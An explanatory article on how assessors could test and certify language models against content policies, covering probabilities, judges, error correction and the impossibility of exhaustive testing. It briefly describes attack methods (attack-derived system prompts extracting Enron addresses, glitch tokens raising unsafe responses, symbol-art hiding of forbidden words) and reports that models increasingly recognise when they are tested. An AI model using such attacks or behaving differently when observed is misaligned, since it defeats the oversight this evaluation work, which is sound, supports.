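# Exhaustive testing and certification of language model content policies

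## What a certificate of content-policy behaviour would claim

A language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. Organisations that offer such models to the public usually write a content policy, the rules on what the model may and may not produce. A policy might forbid instructions for building weapons, or the private details of living people. To certify a model against its policy, an assessor signs a statement, called a certificate, that a named system meets a given claim about its behaviour. The certificate includes the evidence and its limits.

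Exhaustive testing means running every possible input and judging every result. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, so an assessor has to either certify something weaker than "the model never breaks this rule" or support that claim with something other than trials. This choice now matters in practice. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is much less clear what such an auditor could honestly certify.

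### From a prompt to a response

A model handles text in units called tokens. OpenAI estimates that an English token averages four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and its guide *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The prompt is all the text given to the model, including the user's question, any earlier conversation, and usually a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is not shown to the user. The prompt and response together must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window to working memory.

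The model does not produce a response in one go. It computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a method for computing limits on such probabilities, write in this form for a prompt *p* and a response of *n* tokens:

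$$\mu_p(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot that must not reveal private email addresses, and a user asks for the address of a customer, Jane Doe, which was in the model's training text. The first token of the response begins a refusal with probability 0.98 and her address with probability 0.02. Once the address has begun, each of the five tokens needed to finish it has probability 0.9. The model therefore reveals the address with probability 0.02 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.012, or about once in 85 attempts. If every other response complies with the rule, an assessor who asks ten times has an 89% chance of seeing no violation.

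Those figures also depend on a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At temperature 1 the 98-to-2 split is unchanged. At temperature 2 it becomes 87.5 to 12.5, and at 0.5 the address opens the response only about once in 2,400 attempts. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. The University of New Mexico describes this as purely deterministic, while Real Python, a programming tutorial site, warns that even then results are not fully reproducible. Both can be right, because the selection rule is fixed but the scores it uses can vary slightly between runs. An assessor cannot always set the temperature to 0, because Anthropic's programming interface, according to Real Python, rejects any value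 other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

A prompt has a great many possible responses, each with its own probability, so a claim about what the chatbot does with Jane Doe's name has to cover all of them.

### Policy, guard, judge, configuration

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology observes that no universal definition separates good output from bad. Vassilev therefore uses the term "out-of-policy speech" for whatever the organisation hosting the system has decided to disallow. A certificate can likewise attest that the chatbot follows the company's rule about addresses, but not that the rule is a good one. Any vagueness in the rule also makes the certificate's claim vague. For instance, some models write hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer, so the policy must specify whether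 an address that appears only there counts as revealed.

Few operators rely on the model alone. Vassilev lists protective measures ranging from cleaning the training data to network controls. For certification, it is useful to have a narrower term, "guard", for a component that passes or blocks a prompt or a response. The company could put a guard behind its chatbot that blocks any response containing what looks like an email address, unless the address is on a short list of public ones. The model might then produce Jane Doe's address once in 85 attempts without users ever seeing it. Whether that counts as a violation depends on whether the certificate covers the model or the whole chatbot.

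The judge is the procedure that labels a response as complying with the policy or violating it, and every claim in a certificate depends on its accuracy. Researchers in formal verification call it an oracle. The judge is used during the assessment, while the guard runs in service. Using the same code for both is a bad idea, because if the company's filter is also the judge, the measured number of violations is zero by construction, even if the filter misses some. Wadhwa and colleagues ran a test very close to the chatbot example, with addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron. Each prompt listed five people with their addresses, then gave the name of a sixth person from the same email domain. The judge marked a violation if the response contained any of 3,294 known Enron addresses. That rule is precise and easy to apply, though it would miss an address spelled out with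 "at" and "dot".

Finally, the certificate would specify the configuration, which is everything that determines behaviour: the weights (the numbers that training has set inside the model), the system prompt, the guards, the decoding settings such as temperature, the tools the model can call, and the serving software. In the example above, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 made the dangerous first token six times as likely without changing the model. Connecting the chatbot to the customer database could matter far more. Wadhwa and colleagues limit their guarantees to the weights they examined, the prompts they studied, temperature 1 and a maximum response length.

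### Four claims an assessor might sign

With these pieces in place, "the chatbot keeps to its policy" can mean at least four different things.

| Claim | Wording for the chatbot | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, over all prompts | No prompt that fits in the context window leads to a response containing a private address. | A proof, or exhaustive testing |
| Universal, over a stated set | None of the 60,000 prompts on the attached list does. | A check of every prompt on the list that accounts for all its possible responses, or a proof |
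| Distributional | For prompts drawn from last month's traffic, fewer than 1 response in 10,000 contains a private address. | A random sample from that traffic and a statistical limit |
| Test result | The chatbot passed the named set of 500 test prompts on a given date. | A record of the run |

Taken literally, the claim about all prompts is false for most bare models, and no testing is needed to show this. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero, so at temperature 1 any string, including Jane Doe's address, has some minute chance of coming out. An assessor can make the claim tenable with a guard that blocks such strings, with decoding settings that discard unlikely tokens, or with a threshold, so that "no violation" becomes "no prompt gives a violation with probability above one in a million". In their experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues count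 a prompt as safe if compliant responses have at least 90% of the probability. That threshold suits a comparison of models but would be far too lax for a promise about private data. Even with a threshold, someone still has to cover all the prompts, and Vassilev remarks that Earth does not have enough resources to run through every string that fits in a modern context window.

A claim restricted to a stated set of prompts is practical to test. Twenty ways of asking for an address, each combined with the names of 3,000 customers, give 60,000 prompts, and a machine can run them all. Running each prompt once is not enough, because a prompt that sometimes fails can still pass a single run, as the Jane Doe prompt does 98.8% of the time. The assessor has to calculate the probabilities exactly or settle for a statistical statement about each prompt. Either way, the result covers only the listed prompts,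 so it does not apply when a user words the question in a twenty-first way.

A distributional claim is about the violation rate, the probability that a response violates the policy when prompts come from a stated source. A certificate for a rate of 1 in 10,000 can be true even if a chatbot that gives a million responses a month leaks about a hundred addresses a month. The rate also depends heavily on the source of prompts, since people hunting for addresses do not write like last month's customers. In the Enron test, Wadhwa and colleagues paired their requests with system prompts adapted from known attacks, drew 300 of the combinations at random and checked five openly available models. For each model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations in that distribution had a probability above 10% of producing an Enron address. These prompts were hostile by design, so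 the result does not estimate the leak rate of an ordinary chatbot. A low rate on ordinary traffic would likewise be weak evidence that a chatbot is safe against attackers.

A bare test result is the easiest claim to support, but it is only a claim that the judge found no violations on that day, with those random choices. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make evaluation results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Dan Selsam of OpenAI worries that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so evaluators are losing the ability to see how models behave unobserved. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce maintains that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has. That seems fair, but it reflects how little other evidence there is.

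The claim about all prompts is the strongest because it implies the other three, which are less strictly ordered. A claim about a stated set of prompts does not imply a low violation rate unless users are confined to that set, and a low violation rate does not rule out a prompt in the set that fails every time. A single leaked address refutes a strict universal claim, but a distributional claim can still be true after dozens of leaks.

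### Testing, proof and Dijkstra's remark

Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed. Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that a circuit in a machine at his university multiplied two 27-bit numbers correctly. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, roughly 18 million billion. Dijkstra (1970) calculated in *Notes on Structured Programming* that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years, and in *On the reliability of programs* he gave a figure of 30,000. He concluded that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...".

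People often quote Dijkstra's remark without its premise, which is that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box with too many inputs to try. If the inputs are few, testing all of them does show the absence of bugs, as the online essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. For example, a multiplier for 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 input pairs, so anyone can check them all. For mechanisms with too many inputs to test, Dijkstra's answer was to reason from their internal structure.

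One of his examples shows how reasoning can cover cases that no one will ever run. A program fragment halves a number *d* and then, if *d* is no larger than *r*, subtracts *d* from *r*. Suppose 0 ≤ *r* < *d* at the start. After the halving, *r* is less than twice the new *d*. If *d* ≤ *r*, the subtraction brings *r* below *d* and leaves it at zero or above. If *d* > *r*, *r* is already below *d* and does not change. Either way, 0 ≤ *r* < *d* holds again at the end. These two cases cover every pair of numbers that meets the starting condition, because the program has only two branches.

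Engineers have since applied this kind of argument to substantial programs. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved that the code meets a formal specification, using a program that checks each step of the proof. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts seL4 at about 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 of assembly code, and notes that it is small partly because complex functions such as memory management sit outside the kernel and outside the proof. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. The project is assessing its own work, but it is frank about defects, reporting small ones in every class of unverified code in the kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, including working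 hardware and the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor and of the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. An assessor of language models could use that page as a model for stating limits.

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years running randomly generated programs through compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point. One of them, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness for its central part. The bugs they found in CompCert were in the parts that the proof did not cover. In six years of processor time, they found none of the middle-stage errors there that they had found in all the other compilers.

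These successes needed a specification precise enough to reason about and a program whose structure allows the reasoning. Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, went further and urged programmers to develop program and proof together. Nobody develops a language model this way. Training adjusts billions of weights, and no identifiable part of them deals with email addresses, so there is no obvious place to split the argument into two cases. The specification is also imprecise, since "private" has no definite meaning until somebody writes a test for it. The chatbot's guard, however, is ordinary software, perhaps a few dozen lines, and a programmer might well prove that no string of a given shape gets past it. How much an assessor can promise may therefore depend on which component the promise covers.

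This sets the order of the assessor's work. The assessor first fixes the claim, since a proof and a test record support very different claims, and then turns the written policy into criteria a judge can apply. Next, the assessor counts the inputs the claim covers to see whether it is feasible to test them all. If it isn't, the assessor checks what mathematicians have proved impossible before spending money on attempting it. The assessor then chooses a method: structured coverage of the prompt space, random sampling, formal verification of the model, or a redesign of the system to make a guarantee feasible. The certificate comes last, and someone has to keep it valid each time the configuration changes.

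## Turning a written policy into a pass-or-fail check

Once the assessor has fixed the claim, the judge needs a rule for what counts as a violation. Suppose a mathematician proves that the chatbot never outputs any of the 3,000 email addresses in the customer database. The proof does not cover a customer's telephone number, though the policy surely forbids revealing that too. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. Harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation must use a rule that a computer can apply, and the guarantee holds only relative to that rule.

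### From a policy sentence to a rule

The chatbot's policy might contain the sentence "The assistant must not reveal the private contact details of living people." No program can check that as it stands. The assessor has to decide which details count (email addresses, certainly, but perhaps also a workplace), what makes one private, and whether a strong hint amounts to revealing it. The word "living" is hopeless, because nothing in a response shows whether a person is alive, so a practical rule drops it and protects everyone. The result might read:

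> The visible response contains no email address, in ordinary form or spelled out in words, unless the address is on the company's list of public addresses dated 1 October 2026.

This rule is narrower than the policy sentence because it doesn't cover telephone numbers, which need their own rule. It is also wider because it forbids an invented address in a lesson on writing emails. The certificate will cover the rule, so the assessor should record both differences beside it.

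Software can draft such rules. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to split a prompt into separate rules about valid inputs and permitted outputs. A person can edit the rules, and the tool then writes tests for each one. Across four models and 22 prompts of the kind programmers embed in software, these tests led to more non-compliant outputs than tests from a simpler generator.

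One of the prompts asked for the grammatical category of a word and included the instruction "Return only the part of speech tag." One model sometimes added an explanation of its choice, apparently because "only the tag" can mean "the tag and not the full word *noun*". Another often put "Output:" before the tag. The tool turned the instruction into a rule against any additional text or formatting, and Sharma and colleagues concede that even this leaves room for an explanation. A sentence about privacy will be more ambiguous than this short instruction about format. The method looks like an easy and useful way to find out how a model interprets each clause, but they tested it on software prompts, so we can only guess that it would work as well on a content policy.

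### Five kinds of judge

With a rule in hand, the assessor needs a procedure to apply it.

| Judge | What it decides exactly | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned-string list | Whether the response contains a string on the list | Paraphrases, other spellings, anything nobody listed | Almost nothing to run, but someone must keep the list current |
| Static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it | Whether the code matches a pattern for a known flaw | Flaws that have no pattern or that depend on code elsewhere | Little computing, but specialists must write the patterns |
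| Trained classifier | Whether a score from a trained model reaches a threshold | Violations unlike its training examples | Thousands of labelled examples at the start, then very little |
| Language model judge | Whether a particular model, given the policy and the response, outputs "violation" | Cases the model misreads, including responses worded to mislead it | One or more model calls per response, plus human labels to measure its errors |
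| Human panel | Whether most of the reviewers, following written instructions, call it a violation | Harms that need expertise the reviewers lack | Hours of paid reading |

If the chatbot gives Jane Doe's email address as "jane dot doe at example dot com", a check against a list of addresses in their usual form passes the response, but a language model judge probably flags it. If the chatbot instead explains that the company builds every address from a first and last name, the check passes that response too, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it violates the policy.

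The simpler judges, lists and analysers, have the compensating advantage of giving the same verdict on the same text every time, so outsiders can rerun them and a proof can refer to them. A static analyser still cannot settle whether code is secure, since that question is undecidable in general. Classifiers and language model judges can also be repeatable if the assessor fixes their version and settings, but their verdicts depend on millions or billions of weights that nobody can read as an explicit rule. Yin (2026), in the single-author preprint *Grading the Graders*, sensibly warns that a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, because the two may make the same mistakes.

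Human panels are too slow for large test sets. With one response for each of the 60,000 prompts in the earlier example, three people spending a minute each on every response would need 3,000 hours in total. In practice, people label a small sample, and the assessor uses their labels to evaluate a faster judge. Before relying on that evaluation, it helps to know how often competent judges agree.

### What happens when models meet published rules

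Some developers publish long specifications of how their models should behave, and outsiders can test the models against them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 that Google had published for a system called Sparrow. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each statement and kept 20 per statement, 2,360 in all. They then tested 16 models from six developers and used language models to judge whether each response adhered to the statement.

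The researchers' main measure is a minimal standard, which is that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%, and averaging over judges from all three companies changed the scores little. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The scores also don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out a mixture of compliant and non-compliant responses.

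Some of the low scores were due to how the policy was worded. One OpenAI statement tells the assistant to help prevent imminent harm by giving generic advice with a disclaimer. When several models gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in an emergency, the judges marked them all as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's narrow wording, which the judges applied at the expense of its purpose. A literal judge is still better than a forgiving one for certification, because it exposes drafting faults that the policy's owner can correct before anyone signs the certificate.

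Cases are harder when two clauses conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, such as following instructions and giving a company sound advice. They scored how strongly each of twelve models favoured either value and looked for requests on which the models diverged. They then used three models as judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to assess whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification.

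The three judges disagreed even though each had the full specification. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The rule for combining verdicts mattered even more. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models diverged most, the judges' majority vote found all five models at fault in 9.7%, compared with 49.4% when a single judge's verdict against a model was enough.

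These requests were designed to be difficult, so judges would presumably agree more often on a simpler case, such as a leaked email address. The disagreements are useful mainly because they show where the specification has gaps. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote an accurate outline of everything else. OpenAI's o3 rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude counted the omission itself as a failure of accuracy. The specification is unclear on whether a selectively true answer is factual, and using better judges would not fix that.

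In other cases, no response could comply with the whole policy. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that has legitimate research uses but could also do harm. Answering breaks the safety rules, and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of the preferences that language models state and act on, points out that annotators must then decide for themselves which principle takes priority, which gives them wide discretion. An assessor can remove that discretion only by getting the policy's owner to rank the clauses. Otherwise, the assessor certifies the model against the annotators' preferences as well as the policy.

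Research requests also show that the same text may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. Jane Doe is entitled to her own address, but a judge that sees only the response cannot tell whether she or a stalker asked for it. Even if the judge also saw the prompt, a claim there to be Jane Doe would prove little. The company can verify who is asking and give that fact to the judge, or it can forbid the disclosure to everyone, which is much easier to certify but means that Jane will sometimes be refused.

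Harm can also build up over several responses. A user might ask which company Jane works for, then how that company formats its email addresses, then how she spells her surname. Each response passes the check, but together they reveal her address. Wadhwa and colleagues' judges read one complete response at a time, so their guarantees don't cover this kind of violation. An assessor could judge whole conversations instead, but this would take much more work and would still miss a user who spreads the questions over three accounts. A certificate should therefore state what the judge reads at one time, such as a single response or a whole conversation.

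### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even on a clear rule, a judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of compliant responses that it passes. If the true violation rate is θ, the judge flags a share *p* of all responses, made up of correct and false flags:

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

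Solving for θ gives the correction that epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language model judges:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of the chatbot's responses, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.6%. The true violation rate is (0.005 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.796, or about 0.13%. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge flags 50. About 10 of these are real violations and 40 are false alarms, and the judge misses another two or three violations. Four in five flags are wrong, even though the judge correctly passes 99.6% of compliant responses, because almost all responses are compliant.

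The assessor never knows the two judge rates exactly. They come from responses that people have labelled, and Lee and colleagues give the resulting variance of the corrected rate. With *n* test responses, *m*₀ labelled compliant responses and *m*₁ labelled violations, and writing *s*₁ for sensitivity and *s*₀ for specificity, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}{(s_1+s_0-1)^2}$$

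When violations are rare, θ² is tiny and the specificity term dominates the variance. With 10,000 test responses, 1,000 labelled compliant responses and 100 labelled violations, the standard error is 0.27 percentage points, twice the estimate, and the specificity term accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance. The data are consistent with any true rate from zero to roughly 0.65%.

Testing the chatbot more does not remove uncertainty about the judge's errors. If a chatbot never violates the rule and the assessor has unlimited test responses, the judge still flags 0.4% of them. With 1,000 labelled compliant responses, the assessor cannot be sure that all those flags are false. By the formula, the lowest violation rate the assessor can certify with 95% confidence is about 0.4%. Certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 1.7 million labelled compliant responses.

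Having people read every flagged response takes far less work. In the example, they read 50, confirm 10 and discard the rest, so the estimate no longer depends on specificity. It becomes 10 / 0.8, or 12.5 violations per 10,000, and the uncertainty now comes from sensitivity. If the judge caught 40 of 50 known violations, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66%, which would raise the estimate to 15. The measured sensitivity also depends on which violations were known. A judge that always misses spelled-out addresses can score well on a collection that contains none, and people who read only flagged responses won't see the ones it missed.

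Human labels are sometimes better used to estimate the rate directly than to calibrate a judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses with the same number of labels. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, direct labelling gave the smaller variance for all seven judges they tried. Their condition for preferring the judge also fails in the example here, where direct labelling has a variance about five times smaller for a random sample of labels. However, they treat human labels as the truth, and a certified rate of 0.13% means little if competent reviewers disagree about one response in a hundred.

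Reusing old measurements of the judge can also produce wrong estimates. Suppose the next version of the chatbot writes more plainly, and the judge's specificity on its responses rises to 99.9%. If the judge again flags 0.5% of responses, the old calibration again gives 0.13%, but the true rate is now 0.5%, four times as high. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found shifts of this kind in real data. The paper measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies every error in the calibration. When the two models shared one calibration, the biology comparison confidently ranked the wrong one higher. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the judge separately on each model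 before sharing a calibration. For a certificate, that means new labels for each new version of the model, at least until the judge has proved stable.

### Certifying the judge itself

All these calculations require labelled responses that the judge has not been trained on. Labels are expensive, so a developer who adapts a judge to a new policy would like to use all of them for training. But a judge may look better on its training examples than it is, because it may have partly memorised them. PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") account for this effect by bounding a predictor's error on new data by its error on the training sample plus a penalty for the predictor's complexity.

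Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply the idea to judges built from existing guard models. They keep the guard model's weights fixed, train a very small set of adjustments on the new policy's labelled examples, and compress these adjustments into a string of bits. A short string has little room for memorised examples, so its penalty is small. In one case, an adjustment to a model with 8 billion weights takes up 80 bits.

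The quantity they bound is the probability *r* that the judge's verdict differs from the correct label on a new prompt and response. Let *r̂* be its error rate on *n* labelled examples, *K* the length of the code in bits including a short header, and β the permitted chance of failure, 0.05 in their work. In an equivalent form of their theorem, with probability at least 1 − β, *r* satisfies

$$\hat r \ln\frac{\hat r}{r} + (1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r} \;\le\; \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}$$

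The left side measures how far *r* lies from *r̂*, and the right side shrinks as *n* grows. With the 80-bit adjustment, *K* is 91. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the labelled examples, a figure chosen only for illustration, the largest *r* that satisfies the inequality is about 22% with 1,344 examples and 10.7% with 300,567. These are the sizes of two of the four benchmarks that Lamb and colleagues used. On the larger one, BeaverTails, their most compressed judges had certified error limits between 16.9% and 22.6%. A standard adaptation method, whose codes ran to at least 800,000 bits, produced a limit of 100%, which holds for any judge. Compression raised the error on BeaverTails test data by 2 to 7 percentage points.

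These certificates limit the judge's error rate, not the chatbot's violation rate. They also combine false alarms and missed violations in one figure, which is a serious drawback when violations are rare. If 0.13% of responses violate the rule, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 0.13% and a sensitivity of zero. An error limit of 17% allows enough false alarms to obscure a violation rate of 1 in 1,000. To use the correction formula, an assessor would need separate limits for the judge's errors on violations and on compliant responses.

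The theorem holds regardless of how the developer trained the judge, but the underlying guard model and the decompression procedure must have been fixed without reference to the labelled sample. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that the labelled examples and future traffic are independent draws from the same distribution. That distribution can include hostile prompts, and one of the benchmarks consists of attempts to get around models' safety training. But if attackers change their methods after certification, the prompts no longer come from the certified distribution.

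The certificate also goes out of date if the chatbot that the judge checks gets new weights, decoding settings or a new system prompt, or if the mix of prompts it receives changes. Lamb and colleagues note that recomputing the certificate for an unchanged judge takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. The computing is trivial, but people have to label the sample. A company that edits its system prompt every week would need new labels each time.

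## How many prompts there are and which can be enumerated

An assessor with a reliable judge could in principle settle the strongest claim by testing every prompt. Whether this is feasible depends on how many prompts there are.

### Counting token sequences

If a vocabulary has *V* tokens, each position in a prompt can hold any of them. There are therefore *V* × *V* prompts of two tokens and *V*ⁿ prompts of exactly *n* tokens. For a context window of *K* tokens, von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds up the counts for every length, and the sum has a simple closed form:

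$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} V^k = \frac{V^{K+1}-V}{V-1}$$

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, only about one in 200,000 of these prompts are shorter than the maximum length, so they barely affect the total.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists ten openly available models with vocabularies from 32,000 tokens (Mistral-7B) to 262,144 (two versions of Google's Gemma 4). The table below uses a round figure of 200,000 tokens and assumes a machine that can run and evaluate a million prompts a second.

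| Tokens in the prompt | Number of prompts | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 11 hours |
| 3 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 250 years |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 51 million years |
| 8 | 2.6 × 10⁴² | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 23 | 8 × 10¹²¹ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁸ years |
| 1,000,000 | A number with 5.3 million digits | A number of years with 5.3 million digits |

At four characters per token, "What is Jane Doe's email address?" takes about eight tokens, and the table shows that there are too many prompts of that length to test them all. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history, and the number of possible prompts exceeds that figure at 23 tokens. Vassilev's remark that Earth lacks the resources to test a whole context window therefore, if anything, understates the difficulty.

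Changing the assumptions makes little difference to how long a prompt can be and still be tested exhaustively. With Mistral's small vocabulary, the three-token prompts take one year instead of 250, and the count passes 10¹²⁰ at 27 tokens. A machine a billion times faster would add less than two tokens to the length covered in the same time, because each extra token multiplies the work by 200,000.

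The formula overstates the number of different texts, because different sequences of tokens can spell the same characters. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits a given text the same way, so someone who can only type text into the chatbot can't enter the other sequences. It therefore makes sense to count texts directly and leave out the gibberish.

### Keeping only plausible English

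Most sequences of random tokens are nonsense. An assessor can estimate the number of sensible prompts from the information content of English. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded in 1951 that long English passages carry between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. At one bit per character, each additional character doubles the number of plausible texts, whereas a free choice among 26 letters and a space would multiply it by 27.

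A prompt of 100 tokens has about 400 characters. At one bit per character, there are roughly 2⁴⁰⁰, or 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, plausible English prompts of that length, out of about 10⁵³⁰ possible prompts. The plausible prompts alone are about as numerous as Lloyd's estimate of all the operations in the history of the universe. Shannon's lower and upper figures for bits per character give about 10⁷² and 10¹⁵⁶ prompts, which are also too many to enumerate.

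The idea looks more promising for short prompts. At one bit per character, there would be only about 8.6 billion (2³³) plausible questions of 33 characters, the length of the one about Jane Doe, and the imaginary machine could run them all in under two and a half hours. The real number is considerably larger, because one bit per character is an average for text that follows a long run of context, and the opening letters of a text are much harder to guess. The assessor would also need a way to list all the questions, which the estimate doesn't provide.

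A more basic problem is that the estimate counts only typical texts, which together account for nearly all of what people write, and leaves out a huge number of unusual ones. Even a complete test of the typical prompts would therefore support a claim only about ordinary traffic. People trying to break a policy have good reason to write something unusual. Vassilev's examples include requests in rare dialects and an attack that hides the forbidden word in a picture made of typed symbols. If the certificate excludes such prompts, the company needs some way to stop them from reaching the model.

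### Grouping prompts that behave alike

Software testers rarely run every input, even when they could. They sort the inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the program treats the same way, and test one member of each. Dijkstra's program fragment had two branches, so two cases covered every pair of numbers. The method is sound if somebody can show that the members of each group behave alike.

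Ordinary code in front of the model sometimes provides such a proof. Suppose the company's software converts every question to lower case before the model receives it. The question about Jane Doe contains 26 letters, so a user can capitalise it in 2²⁶, or about 67 million, ways. The conversion program is simple enough that a tester can inspect it and confirm that all of these versions reach the model as the same prompt, so one test covers the whole group.

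A language model can respond differently to prompts that look identical on the screen. Tang and colleagues studied glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model handles wrongly. For example, a model given the string "fortawesome" described a fort-building game, but when a space split it into "fort awesome", the model correctly described a library of icons. The researchers then searched, for each faulty token, for another sequence of tokens that spells exactly the same characters. Substituting these sequences repaired 85% of the faulty tokens on average across ten models.

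The substitution also reduced unsafe responses. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them before the substitution and 6.1% after it. Both percentages are approximate, because the responses were judged by a language model that agreed with human labels 93% of the time, but the gap is wide. If the same text can get a safe response in one tokenization and an unsafe response in another, an assessor can hardly assume that two paraphrases belong in one group.

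As a model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position, and it uses the final state at the last position to predict the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always produce different last states. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective, and it loses no information about its input. This result seems at first to rule out grouping prompts.

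Their proof concerns the usual kind of language model, a transformer that reads from left to right. Take two different prompts *s* and *s*′, and write *r*(*s*; θ) for the last state that a model with weights θ computes for *s*. The squared distance between the two states is

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The operations inside such a model are smooth enough to make *h* real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token through. Otherwise, one part of the model can copy an earlier differing token to the end.

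Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can stretch and bend regions of possible weights but cannot flatten one into such a set. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

The researchers also looked for counterexamples by comparing the last states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models. No two states coincided. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was a millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collision. With a vocabulary the size of Gemma 3's, this required 343 billion comparisons. These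 tests cover a tiny share of all prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to next-token probabilities. If it is right, no two prompts give exactly the same probabilities, at least for a model that computes with unlimited precision. An assessor who grouped prompts only when the model's probabilities matched exactly would then have one prompt in each group and would still have to test every prompt.

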